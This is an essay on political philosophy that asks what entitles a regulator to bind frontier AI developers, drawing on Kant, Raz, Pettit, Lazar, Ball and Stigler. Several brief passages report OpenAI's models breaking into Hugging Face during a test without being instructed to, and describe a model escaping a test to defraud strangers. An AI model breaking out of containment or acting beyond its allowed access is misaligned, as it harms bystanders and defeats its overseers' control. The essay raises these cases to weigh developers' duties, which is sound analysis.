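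Hobbes and Locke traced the need for government to human failings such as selfishness and ignorance. Kant thought people would need government "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". So a developer misses the point if it defends its release by describing how sincere and talented its safety team is, because a Kantian can accept that description and still deny that the team may decide for everybody else.

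Accident law's standard of reasonable care reflects this idea. As Ripstein points out, if doing your best were enough, my right to safety would depend on your abilities and judgment. If the developer could rely on its own estimate to decide whether to release the model, an optimistic company would owe the public less protection than a pessimistic one.

The argument applies to evaluators too, so some critics of AI companies may like it less. The evaluators' figure of 1 in 1,000 is also an opinion. If they are a private group that nobody appointed, the developer has no more duty to accept their figure than they have to accept the developer's. The estimate can bind the developer only through a public body acting under a law. That body can make mistakes, just as a country's highest court can. Ripstein says the court's decision is final because the court has public authorisation to decide for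 everyone, not because it is infallible.

Agreements among companies can't replace such a body. Kant accepted that people without a state might follow common rules and even settle disputes by an agreed procedure, but any of them could withdraw when their aims changed. The White House accord looks like this kind of association.

### Risks to people's bodies, and rivals who carry on

Most of Kant's argument is about property, but Ripstein concludes that the state must be able to set the standards for bodily safety too. Kant thought that you have a right to your own body without a legislature creating it, and that you may defend yourself even where there is no state. But people can still disagree about what counts as wronging someone's body. Ripstein asks whether I wrong you if I shout and startle you, without touching you, while you stand at the edge of a cliff. Physical measurements can't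 settle that question. Whether a 1-in-1,000 risk of a pandemic wrongs the people exposed to it is a similar question, since the release will probably injure nobody.

The difference between bodies and property does matter when a developer complains about its rivals. Kant held that you need not respect other people's possessions until you have some assurance that they will respect yours. Ripstein notes that this argument applies only to acquired rights, such as property and contracts. A developer therefore can't use it to justify endangering other people's bodies until Chinese companies hold back, and most of the people at risk are not its rivals anyway.

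Kant also explains why enforcement is permissible, which Estlund does not. In *Authority and Coercion*, Ripstein argues that Kant starts with how people may legitimately be forced to treat one another, whereas many philosophers first ask what people ought to do and then whether the state may make them do it. His main example is a creditor's right to make a debtor pay, which is different from a right to punish the debtor for not paying. Similarly, an order that holds back a dangerous release can keep the developer within the limits of other people's rights, whether or not a fine follows.

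The argument is less secure across borders. According to Hodgson's *Kant on Property Rights and the State* (2011), Kant's central claim is that rational agents who share a territory may be forced to live under a state. A developer in California and a farmer in Malawi share no territory. An American agency could have authority over the developer, but to the farmer its decision about acceptable risk is still someone else's opinion.

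Kant's conditions also rule out some government actions. He required a legislature to make law, an executive to enforce it and courts to settle disputes under it. On this account, officials who act without legal authorisation are private people imposing their will. The restriction on Anthropic's models that ARI described in June 2026 was not based on a frontier AI statute. Unless some other law gave officials that power, a Kantian should say that Anthropic had no duty to comply, though complying may have been prudent.

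A government that has laws and courts but runs them badly is a harder case. On Ripstein's reading, Kant distinguishes despotism, which people should put up with, from barbarism, which they may resist. Crooked Timber's *Ripstein, Kant and barbarism* (2010) questions whether this distinction separates real states cleanly. If a rival company had captured the agency, for instance, a Kantian would probably tell the developer to go to court and obey in the meantime, but it is unclear how corrupt the agency would have to be before that advice changed.

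### Raz: authority as a service

A regulator could meet all of Kant's conditions and still be worse than the developer at judging danger. Raz required more of an authority. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he considers what could justify subjecting one's will to that of another. He had already given his answer, the normal justification thesis, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On this thesis, someone normally has authority over you if you are likely to act better on the reasons you already have by following their orders than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

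The developer has a very strong reason not to kill people, whether or not it recognises that reason. If obeying the agency would help it avoid killing people more reliably than following its own judgment would, the agency has authority over it, even if the developer would rather take the risk.

Obeying an agency only when you agree with it wastes this advantage. Suppose a developer faces 100 decisions about whether to release a model or wait. On its own it would get 90 right, and the agency would get 95 right:

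| | Agency right | Agency wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer right** | 87 | 3 |
| **Developer wrong** | 8 | 2 |

If the developer obeys the agency only when it agrees, it does what it would have done anyway and gets 90 right. If it always obeys, it gets 95. The two disagree 11 times, and the agency is right in 8 of those cases. The developer would do better to follow its own judgment in the other 3, but it can't tell which 3 they are. Raz concluded that an order should replace the reasons it was based on, and that people defeat the order's purpose if they weigh it against those reasons again.

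Raz noticed that some mistakes are obvious even to people who haven't redone the work. If you add thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and get a whole number, you know the total is wrong. But a total can be off by thousands without your noticing. Raz left open whether clearly mistaken decisions are binding. If they aren't, the developer could ignore an evaluation of the wrong model, but not one that merely used different statistical assumptions than it would have chosen.

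### When the developer knows more

The numbers could easily be the other way round. The developer built the model, observed its training and employs many of the people who understand it best. If the developer would get 95 decisions right and the agency only 90, the agency has no authority over it in this area. Raz accepted results like this, writing that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. On his view a law can bind one company and not another, so a developer that knows more than its regulator has a serious argument against obeying.

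However, good decisions depend on freedom from bias as well as knowledge. Raz recognised that an authority may do better because it is less open to bias, and a company that stands to earn billions from a release has an obvious bias. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff had a warning that outsiders lacked, and still let the test continue. People with less expertise but nothing to gain might have stopped it, although one incident can't show who decides better on average.

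Regulators have biases too. The public will blame an official who allows a disaster, but few people will notice that a useful model was released late. Officials are therefore likely to err towards delay, which may be the better error. Suppose that in 100 decisions the agency orders 15 needless delays, while the developer makes one mistake that kills a million people. The developer is right 99 times and the agency only 85, but obeying the agency is still better unless each delay causes more than about 67,000 deaths. So a regulator can pass Raz's test even if it is wrong more often than the company it regulates.

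A different reply to the expert developer is that, however well it knows its own model, it can't set a rule for its rivals, so coordination requires an outside agency. When two companies race although both would rather slow down, as in the earlier example, an agency could get them to slow down without knowing anything they don't. It could also limit the combined risk from ten companies' releases, each of which might look acceptable to the company making it.

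This reply works only if the agency can regulate enough of the rivals, and it supports some orders much better than others. It can justify a common waiting period or a common threshold, but it doesn't show that the agency is a better judge of whether a particular model could help someone make a pathogen. On that question, the developer can still object that it knows more than the agency, unless the agency can show that bias has distorted the developer's judgment.

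Even a regulator that makes better decisions than a developer may lack the standing to give it orders. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, discusses a counterexample that the philosopher Stephen Darwall brought against Raz's test for authority. Darwall's general objection is that being a reliable guide doesn't give you a right to command. If a rival's chief safety engineer has better judgment than the developer's whole staff, the developer would be wise to follow her advice but has no duty to obey her. Raz replied that meeting his test isn't always sufficient for authority. That reply is reasonable, but it means an agency can't rest its claim on expertise alone. Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*, likewise argues that the test fails to capture when a democracy's authority is legitimate.

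### What the regulator has to be like

| | What must be true of the regulator | Must the developer wait if it is right about this model? | May the regulator enforce the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estlund** | It does an important job well enough that refusing its authority would be wrong | Yes, unless the error is grave | Needs a separate argument |
| **Kant** | It acts under public law, with courts to settle disputes | Yes, until a court or the legislature changes the decision | Yes |
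| **Raz** | Obeying it leads to better decisions than the developer would make alone | Yes, if the regulator does better on decisions of this kind | Needs a separate argument |

The Massachusetts proposal gave nobody the power to stop a release, so the order a developer would have had to obey was to let the evaluators in.

For a Kantian, that order would bind the developer because a legislature had made it and courts could hear disputes about it. Evaluators from private firms would have only the powers that the statute gave them. Google's objection that no testing standards exist yet would matter little, unless the law was too vague for a court to apply. The objection is serious for Raz, because without standards it is hard to show that listening to the evaluators would improve anyone's decisions. Estlund would ask whether the evaluators were competent enough to make it wrong to refuse them.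 They could be that competent without knowing as much as the developer.

A panel of leading AI researchers chosen by the companies might pass Raz's test but fail Kant's, and it would need a statute to fix that. An understaffed state agency might have the opposite problem, which it could fix by hiring better people.

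## Private power and public authorisation

Estlund, Kant and Raz ask what entitles a regulator to give a developer orders. But the developer also makes decisions that other people must accept, and nobody elected or appointed it to make them. If the developer in the release example goes ahead against the evaluators' advice, it alone decides how much risk 8 billion people will bear. Some political philosophers hold that anyone with power over others must show a right to it. On that view the burden of proof shifts to the developer, and if it can't meet that burden, it has little ground to complain when the public sets limits.

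The complaint applies to cautious decisions as well as reckless ones. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its most capable model and offered it to about 50 vetted partners instead. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, accepts that this may have been the responsible course, but objects that a single private firm made the decision without public deliberation and without being accountable to anyone.

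### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom around the idea of domination. In his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices, at will and with impunity, even if it never does. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) sets out this definition and applies Pettit's theory to AI companies.

Pettit's standard example is a slave whose master is kind and never gives an order. Nobody interferes with the slave, but everything the slave does depends on the master's continuing goodwill. Isaiah Berlin had compared freedom to having open doors in front of you. Pettit replies in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut them whenever he likes. In an interview with Persuasion, he gives the example of the Stamp Act, a tax on the American colonies.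 The British Parliament repealed it in the 1760s but declared that it still had the right to impose such taxes, so the colonists still had a master.

A well-meaning company can still dominate people. Suppose a hospital runs its records and rotas on one developer's model, under terms the developer may rewrite at any time. Even if the developer has never cut anyone off, the hospital's managers will hesitate to criticise it publicly. Better values at the company would make interference less likely, but would leave the managers just as dependent on its goodwill.

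The theory fits the release example less well. Hamilton explains that for Pettit, interference is unjust only when someone more or less intentionally worsens another person's choices. Accidentally taking a stranger's favourite seat on the train does not count. If a terrorist uses the model to start an epidemic, the developer does not intend that either. A defender of the theory can answer that the developer chose to run the risk, and that everyone's safety depends on its goodwill while nobody can stop it. This answer is reasonable but stretches the idea of domination, and the rights of the people at risk explain the wrong more directly. Domination is a stronger complaint against a developer's power to cut people off, mislead them or spy on them.

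### Lazar: what power is for, how it is used and who holds it

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, makes a similar demand for different reasons. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. He doesn't adopt Pettit's theory, because he thinks no society could remove the possibility of interference. He objects to power over others because it exposes them to a risk of wrongful interference, ranks them below the powerful and takes shared decisions away from them.

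To answer these objections, the powerful must have a good enough purpose, use their power in the right way, and have a right to use it. A wise and benign dictator might meet the first condition, but Lazar thinks people would still have good reason to overthrow him. The conditions are strictest for those who govern, that is, those who settle and enforce an institution's rules. They must act within limits, follow rules that people can know in advance, and be open to challenge and removal. Their right to govern must come from the people they govern, through a democratic process.

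Lazar adds that people must be able to tell whether these conditions are met. Suppose a town picks 100 residents at random to be special litter constables, but does it in secret and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up a wrapper you did not drop. The constable cannot prove the appointment, and you have no way to check it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables authority.

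Companies that govern through AI therefore owe the public an explanation that shows which rules they applied, what evidence they used, whether they treated similar cases alike and who was responsible. They don't have to account for every calculation inside a model, which nobody can yet do. Lazar's example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When it refused a request, the cause might have been its original training, its later fine-tuning or a separate filter, and the refusal matched OpenAI's published terms only loosely.

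A developer might object that publishing its tests for biological weapons would help terrorists. Lazar has an answer, because he thinks the developer owes its explanation mainly to the political community, whose representatives can receive it in private. Armed forces already explain secret operations to elected representatives in this way.

A company that decides what its chatbot will refuse to discuss is governing its users in Lazar's sense. Releasing a model that might help a stranger make a pathogen is different, because it sets no rules for the people it endangers. Lazar did not write his strictest conditions for that case, but it still falls under his general claim that all power over others needs justifying and that the standard of justification rises with the stakes.

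### Why clicking "I agree" is not enough

Lazar is sceptical of the reply that users authorised companies by accepting their terms of service. First, other people bear some of the burdens of agreeing. If you share your data, a company can use it to draw conclusions about people who never shared theirs, and you have no right to accept that on their behalf. Second, consent counts only if you had a reasonable alternative, and giving up digital services altogether is too great a sacrifice to be one.

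The point about alternatives is weaker for chatbots than for the digital world as a whole, because several companies offer good chatbots and a dissatisfied user can switch. But Stanger points out that users cannot take their history with one company's system to a competitor. The point about harm to others is enough by itself in the release example. Even if every customer had read and freely accepted the terms, they could not have accepted a risk of death on everybody else's behalf.

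### Public authorship, public reasons and a second look

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) turns demands like Lazar's into advice for lawmakers. Abiri uses "legitimacy" as sociologists do, to mean that the people subject to a power widely believe its holder uses it rightfully. A popular company could be legitimate in that sense and still lack moral permission to do what it does.

Abiri proposes three principles. Integration means that the important rules for AI should come from institutions people already accept as rule-makers, such as legislatures, agencies or supervised professional bodies. Familiarity means that those institutions should publish the rules and the reasons for them in a form ordinary people can follow, with a record of each change. Contestation means that anyone affected by a decision can have it reviewed, on a fixed timetable, by someone impartial who has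 the power to correct it.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, does well on reasons and badly on the other two. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist who has helped design oversight at Meta, praises its thoughtfulness but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at any time. The essay compares the company to Frederick the Great, the tolerant Prussian king whose reforms depended on his staying alive.

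An appeals body does not solve the problem if the company controls it. Facebook created an Oversight Board to review decisions about users' posts, and the board's funding eventually passed $200 million. But according to Stanger, Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules in January 2025 without consulting the board. Abiri argues that such bodies can improve how a company uses its power but can't justify the company having that power.

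Abiri also reports research from China which found that putting a policy into legal form made people regard it as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship and the law protected no rights. A government could therefore win acceptance for a bad AI rule by following some of Abiri's advice. Because the public can accept a rule that is not morally permissible, the three principles need a moral argument behind them. The most developed one comes from theories of democracy.

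### Equal votes on a shared danger

People sincerely disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much danger its benefits are worth, yet a model is either released or held back for everyone. Jeremy Waldron called this need for a common decision despite disagreement the "circumstances of politics". In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argued that majority voting respects people in these circumstances because it counts everyone's view and gives each the same weight. When a company decides by itself, only the views of a few executives count, whereas in a vote each executive would have one vote like everyone else.

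Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, objects to Waldron's argument. He denies that disagreement alone obliges a government to be neutral between the competing views, or that majority voting is desirable because it is neutral. People also disagree about procedures, so someone who wants scientists to decide will not regard a popular vote as neutral.

Thomas Christiano's argument in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011) depends less on neutrality. He argues that a society must treat its members as equals in a way that they can all see. Because they disagree about which laws are just, they can see this equal treatment in a procedure that gives each of them an equal say rather than in the content of the laws, provided that everyone also has basic liberties and a minimum income.

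On this view, equal votes are especially fitting where people have roughly equal stakes. Christiano has in mind societies whose members' basic interests are so interdependent that everyone has about as much to lose. A risk of mass death is an even clearer case, since each person has one life to lose. Decisions about how friendly a chatbot should sound, by contrast, do not require a national vote.

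Giving everyone an equal say could also explain why the losing side must comply. Viehoff (2014) argues in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that disobeying a democratic law fails to respect other people's equality. A developer that ignores a rule because it trusts its own estimate gives its judgment more weight than everyone else's. Kant also denied that private judgment could settle such disputes, but he would have accepted a lawful public authority that nobody had elected.

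This argument supports a public decision whether it permits a release or forbids it. If Congress debated the evidence and voted to allow releases at odds of 1 in 1,000, the argument would support the developer against an official who wanted to stop a release. It also does little for people abroad, who have no vote in Congress.

A developer can go further and argue that legislatures have already decided, since they know about frontier AI and could have forbidden risky releases, but most have not. This argument has force because people in a free society normally need no permission to do what the law allows. But Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which counts for little if the person giving it doesn't know what they are agreeing to. A legislature that has never seen the evaluators' report has not approved a 1-in-1,000 risk. Its silence doesn't give the evaluators a right to block the release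 either, which suggests that the legislature should take the matter up.

### What polls and petitions can show

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the model liability bill, organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in". The ban would take the decision away from developers. In its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complains that companies are pursuing a dangerous technology without broad public consent.

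The signatories of the call to ban superintelligence included AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 names, including five Nobel laureates. The list shows that the worry crosses party lines, but signatories choose themselves, so most people may not share it.

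Polls are better evidence of that. The institute surveyed about 2,000 American adults shortly before it published the statement. A comment under the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, and 5% supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". The wording favoured the institute's position. Few people will support something described as unregulated, and waiting for proof sounds harmless if the question doesn't mention the downsides of delay.

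In April and May 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Of these, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Because the question included a trade-off, this is stronger evidence of support for binding limits, although it did not specify which rules or how much they would slow development. Both polls predate the events of 2026.

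Opinions like these can change once people study a proposal. Stanger describes how Taiwan's government brought together 447 representative citizens online in 2024 to discuss fraudulent advertisements made with AI. Many at first favoured making platforms disclose how their algorithms work, but support fell by 27.5 points after they weighed the drawbacks. Nearly nine in ten backed making platforms detect and label AI-generated content.

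A poll can undermine a developer's claim that the public has accepted the risk, and it can show legislators that voters care, but it can't authorise a limit. Respondents aren't deciding anything, haven't seen the text of a rule, and can't be held to account for the result. People outside the sample have no say.

The superintelligence statement calls for "buy-in" but does not specify whether a poll, a vote or a treaty would count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to show how the ban could work. The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². A council initially made up of the United States and China would govern it. Scher and colleagues choose those two because no agreement could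 work without them, and they concede that the political will does not yet exist. They may be right about the membership as a practical matter, but a council of two governments, one of which does not face competitive elections, falls far short of giving everyone at risk an equal say.

### Uninformed and oppressive majorities

A developer may ask why it should defer to voters when most of them know very little about machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* traces this objection to Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule, and reports plenty of modern evidence that citizens are ill-informed about politics.

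Defenders of democracy sometimes answer with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785, but it is little help on a technical question that most voters have never studied. If 1,001 people vote independently on a question with two answers, and each is 55% likely to be right, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. But if each is only 45% likely to be right, the majority will be wrong just as often. Voters also follow the same news and parties, so their mistakes are not independent.

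Rule by experts has its own weakness, since any test of expertise tends to select people with similar backgrounds and biases. This is a pressing concern in AI because many of the people best able to judge a frontier model work for a developer or own shares in one.

A better answer is to have voters and their representatives decide whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would be acceptable, and have an agency estimate whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, which voters can't judge. Pettit favours this arrangement for specialised tasks such as setting interest rates. He would have officials appointed under public scrutiny because elections would tempt them to please their supporters. The division is imperfect, since experts make value judgments when they decide which dangers to test for. But it does mean that voters' ignorance of machine learning is a poor reason to leave both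 questions to the developer.

Christiano accepts that majorities can also be oppressive, and argues that a democratic decision loses its authority when it clearly violates core democratic or liberal rights. His example is a law that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. The harm is small, but democracy's authority comes from treating people as equals, so a law that openly treats someone as less than equal has no authority.

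Making a company wait for a safety test is far from that line. Some proposals come closer, such as that of Scher and colleagues, who would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. A law against certain kinds of scientific inquiry affects freedom of thought and expression much more than a product delay does, and a democratic vote for such a law would not settle whether it was permissible.

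In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) distinguishes the majority that makes a decision from the majority whose interests the decision serves, and thinks tyranny is a danger mainly when the two coincide. They coincide when millions of voters restrain half a dozen companies for their own protection. That is a reason to check whether the voters fear a real danger or dislike rich technologists. It doesn't make the limit tyrannical, because the companies lose time and money while the voters are protecting their own lives.

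### Power in ordinary firms

If power over others always needs public authorisation, this requirement may seem to cover every bakery and bank. Theorists of domination face a version of this problem. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a professor whose students could drive her out of the classroom if they all decided to. If that possibility is enough for domination, everyone is dominated all the time, and complaining of domination is meaningless. One reply is that the students are not organised, so none can count on the others to join in. A company can't use that reply, since it is already organised to act.

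There are other reasons why the charge does not apply to bakeries. A customer who dislikes the bread can go elsewhere, and a baker who poisons people goes to prison, so the baker has little power to act with impunity. Lazar also asks for much less justification when the stakes are low. Drug companies and chemical plants hold dangerous power, but most countries already make them answer to a regulator. The comparison with ordinary firms therefore supports limits on frontier developers at least as much as it counts against such limits.

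*The Enlightened Absolutists* argues that AI developers may become harder to hold in check than other companies. A drug company that behaves badly can be sued, regulated or outcompeted. A developer whose systems could outwit its regulators and rivals might escape all three, so constraints would have to be in place before it built such systems. This is a forecast, and developers today do face lawsuits and European fines. To the extent that these work, developers no longer act with impunity, and the charge of domination weakens. The argument can therefore justify making developers accountable, but it gives no reason to ban the technology once they are.

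### A state strong enough to restrain developers

Giving the government more power over AI could make the problem of domination worse, because a government has police, prisons and taxes, which a frontier developer lacks. Pettit concedes that any state able to protect people from private domination is probably able to dominate them itself.

Pettit answers that citizens must control how the state uses its power. Laws will always disappoint somebody, so his test is whether the losers can regard an unwelcome decision as tough luck, because they had an equal share in controlling the people who made it and have no good reason to suspect that someone rigged it against them. He thinks this takes published laws, entrenched rights, elections, and courts and a free press in which people can challenge officials.

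The American review of new models fails this test. Under the order that President Trump signed in June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify through a classified process, and Stanger reports that the detailed framework went privately to a handful of companies. Stanger finds the review as opaque as the corporate decisions it was meant to check. A developer pressed to delay a model could not tell whether it had failed a fair evaluation or displeased an official. The Massachusetts proposal did better, because elected legislators debated it in public and evaluators would publish a version of their findings.

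It also matters how much a limit adds to the state's existing power. A state that can already close a factory or recall a car gains fairly little from being able to delay a model under published rules and with a right of appeal. It would gain far more by taking over the models and running them, because it could then use them to watch its citizens and predict their behaviour. The fear of a too-powerful state is therefore a much stronger objection to nationalising frontier AI than to making its developers wait for a test.

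## The case against binding outside limits

Many opponents of AI regulation share Pettit's fear of an overbearing state, but they would respond by giving the state less to do. Apart from sceptics who deny that any moral standard binds anyone, most of these opponents would accept some rules but think the proposed ones are clumsy or open to abuse. A few believe that nobody may restrain a company before it has harmed someone, which would rule out every limit in the release example.

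### Innocent until proven guilty

The presumption of liberty puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to coerce. Inserra applies it to AI in his Cato Institute paper, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (2024). He argues that governments should treat most uses of AI as "innocent until proven guilty" and let people experiment without asking permission, because nobody has made a convincing case that the technology is generally harmful. He compares current fears to those of the Luddites and points out that criminals have always used new tools for their own ends. President Trump similarly thinks that existing police and courts are sufficient safeguards, according to Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026).

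The presumption matters because, if developers had to prove that their models would never hurt anyone, officials could ban any model just by imagining a disaster.

"Innocent until proven guilty" is a rule for criminal trials, in which a court decides whether to punish someone for a past act. Governments need less proof for some other uses of force. Health officials may quarantine a traveller exposed to Ebola for 21 days, even though the traveller is probably healthy. The quarantine isn't a punishment, it has an end date, and other people might be infected if officials waited for proof. Delaying a release for tests is more like a quarantine than a conviction. An indefinite ban is harder to defend this way, because no date or test result would end it.

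The presumption also leaves open how much evidence is enough to defeat it. Joel Feinberg, who thought liberty should be the default, proposed a sliding scale in *Harm to Others* (1984). The graver the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state may forbid the conduct, and the more valuable the conduct, the more risk is reasonable. On this scale, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths might justify a delay, while the same chance of a stolen password would not. Inserra himself accepts "extreme caution" for autonomous weapons and says AI companies should stop their models from giving out instructions for bioweapons, though he doesn't say the law should require it.

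Murray Rothbard, an American libertarian, left much less room for exceptions. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), he argued that people may use force only against a palpable, immediate and direct threat, since anything looser gives aggressors an excuse to attack. Rothbard would presumably let you stop someone about to fire a six-chamber revolver with one bullet in it at your head. It would be strange to lose that right if the gun had a thousand chambers. So a libertarian can't dismiss the evaluators' estimate just because the probability it gives is low.

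If a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, a libertarian can argue that the aggressor is the terrorist and not the developer, just as a chemistry teacher is not to blame for a former pupil's bomb. This is a serious objection to limits that aim to prevent misuse, but it doesn't apply when a model causes harm that no person chose. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, nobody had told them to, so the obvious party to restrain is the company that ran the test. Even a strict libertarian should therefore be open to limits on how developers contain their models.

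### Rules for a technology that keeps changing

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has a more practical objection. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he accepts that frontier AI could do grave harm and that a free society may guard against catastrophic misuse, but he doubts that a central government regulator could do this well.

One argument against binding limits is that AI changes faster than the legal definitions they rely on. Lawmakers often identified frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Developers then found they could greatly improve a model with further training after the main run, and Ball notes that many of the thresholds would have missed the resulting "reasoning" models. He would rather regulate companies than models. New York's switch from computing power to revenue is a step in that direction.

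He also expects Congress to underfund the agencies, and the agencies to be slow to adopt the AI tools they would need for the job. The bureau that enforces American export controls on AI chips has had bipartisan support, yet Ball found it short of money and reliant on outdated computer systems. Some people who want strict limits share part of this worry. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow to keep up with AI.

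David Sacks objected in August 2026 that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a DMV for AI, referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) answers that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

Ball had made some of these points about SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, he objected that, on his reading of the draft, a developer who wrongly certified a model as safe would risk four years in prison for perjury. He also feared that the bill would hold back small companies such as the French startup Mistral, which then had fewer than 50 employees. But in the same essay he supported a binding rule that would make frontier developers report information.

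The more a rule depends on prediction, the more the knowledge problem matters. A detailed code of safety measures may be out of date within a year. Rules that require developers to report serious incidents or wait 60 days before release need hardly any foresight. A duty to test falls in between, because evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of. If nobody can foresee what a model will do, that is also a reason to test it before release.

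### Ball's alternative, and the developers who stay out

Under Ball's plan, a legislature would create a commission to license several private bodies independent of the industry. These bodies would write competing safety standards and audit their members once a year. A developer could join any of these bodies, or none. If it earned a certificate, people harmed by a user's misuse of its model could not sue it in tort unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that California enacted SB 813 in 2026, a bill that began as a proposal to give certified developers similar protection.

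Developers might all choose the most lenient body. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations, and every developer that body had certified would then lose its protection. A careful company would therefore have reason to avoid a lax body, since it could lose its own certificate because of another developer's recklessness.

Ball defends the protection from lawsuits by comparing AI with electricity and the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company. He also imagines a spring whose water gives human intelligence to creatures that have none, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything anyone then does with that intelligence. The telephone comparison has limits, because a developer can test whether its model helps people make pathogens, while a telephone company has no similar way to screen for its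 callers' crimes. Ball also points out that many of these older industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Their history suggests that it might be fair to give a company relief from lawsuits in return for regulation, but it is poor support for exempting a company from both.

Developers who stay out would remain under ordinary tort law. Ball regards this as a fair contest between the two systems, but tort law is a weak check on the developer in the release example. That developer expects to pay only about $1 million in damages for a catastrophe, so it would not accept a $2 billion delay to be protected from those damages. Everyday lawsuits over fraud or stalking could make the certificate more valuable, but the plan still gives developers less reason to join the more they underestimate the danger of catastrophe.

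Under the plan, people injured by a certified developer's customers would also lose a claim against the developer that they never agreed to give up. Ball offers a variant that would partly restore this claim by weakening or removing the developer's protection once the damage passes a threshold such as $500 million. He would also keep developers liable for what their models do during the developers' own tests. More than a year before the Hugging Face breach, he gave the example of a model that escapes from a test and defrauds strangers online.

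### Stigler and the rules companies ask for

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give an industry things it could not get by itself, such as a ban on new competitors. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $1 each and brings three companies $100 million between them. No customer will spend an afternoon fighting over $1, but the companies will hire lobbyists.

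One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. He also studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and tighter where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed directly with trucks.

Critics have applied this theory to the AI companies that ask for rules. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports the criticism that OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for some regulation could help the leading laboratories and make it harder for smaller rivals to keep up. Sacks has made the same charge. Hiltzik, who wants more regulation than Sacks does, writes in the Los Angeles Times that the industry favours rules as long as it has designed them. He recalls that Sam Bankman-Fried,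 then a cryptocurrency tycoon, asked Congress in 2022 to put his industry under an underfunded agency instead of a more aggressive one. Hiltzik sees a similar danger in OpenAI's proposal to make a federal standards centre the main AI regulator, because almost every AI company belongs to a consortium run by the centre's parent agency.

Sacks fears that rules will keep newcomers out, while Hiltzik worries they will be too weak to constrain anyone. Ball adds that groups outside the industry may capture the regulator. Lawyers, doctors and teachers could all press a central regulator to slow down products that compete with them, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's output. He thinks big technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

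Stigler's theory is a much stronger objection to some designs than to others. Companies gain most from capturing an agency that controls who may enter a market, so a licensing panel staffed by the leading companies would be an obvious target. A duty that starts at $500 million in revenue is less useful to them, because it exempts small competitors until they reach that size. The Massachusetts evaluations don't look like a rule the industry sought for itself, since OpenAI and Google opposed them. Anthropic supported them and might gain if it already does much of what the law would require, because its rivals would then have to pay for the same work.

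Even if Anthropic would gain, the rule might still be a good one. In "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on principle, while bootleggers supported them because they were good for business. The bootleggers' profits don't refute the Baptists' argument, but they are a reason to read the law's details closely. Refusing to regulate doesn't free the public from the industry's influence either, since the companies then make every decision themselves. A rule captured by the industry does more harm than no rule mainly when it overrides stricter laws or shields companies from lawsuits.

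### Licences and the First Amendment

Inserra's main concern is free expression. Some governments want AI models to avoid "misinformation" or "hate speech". People use these models to write, translate and learn, so officials who decide what a model may produce would gain influence over what its users can read and write. He thinks competition protects users better, because anyone who dislikes one model's restrictions can quickly switch to another.

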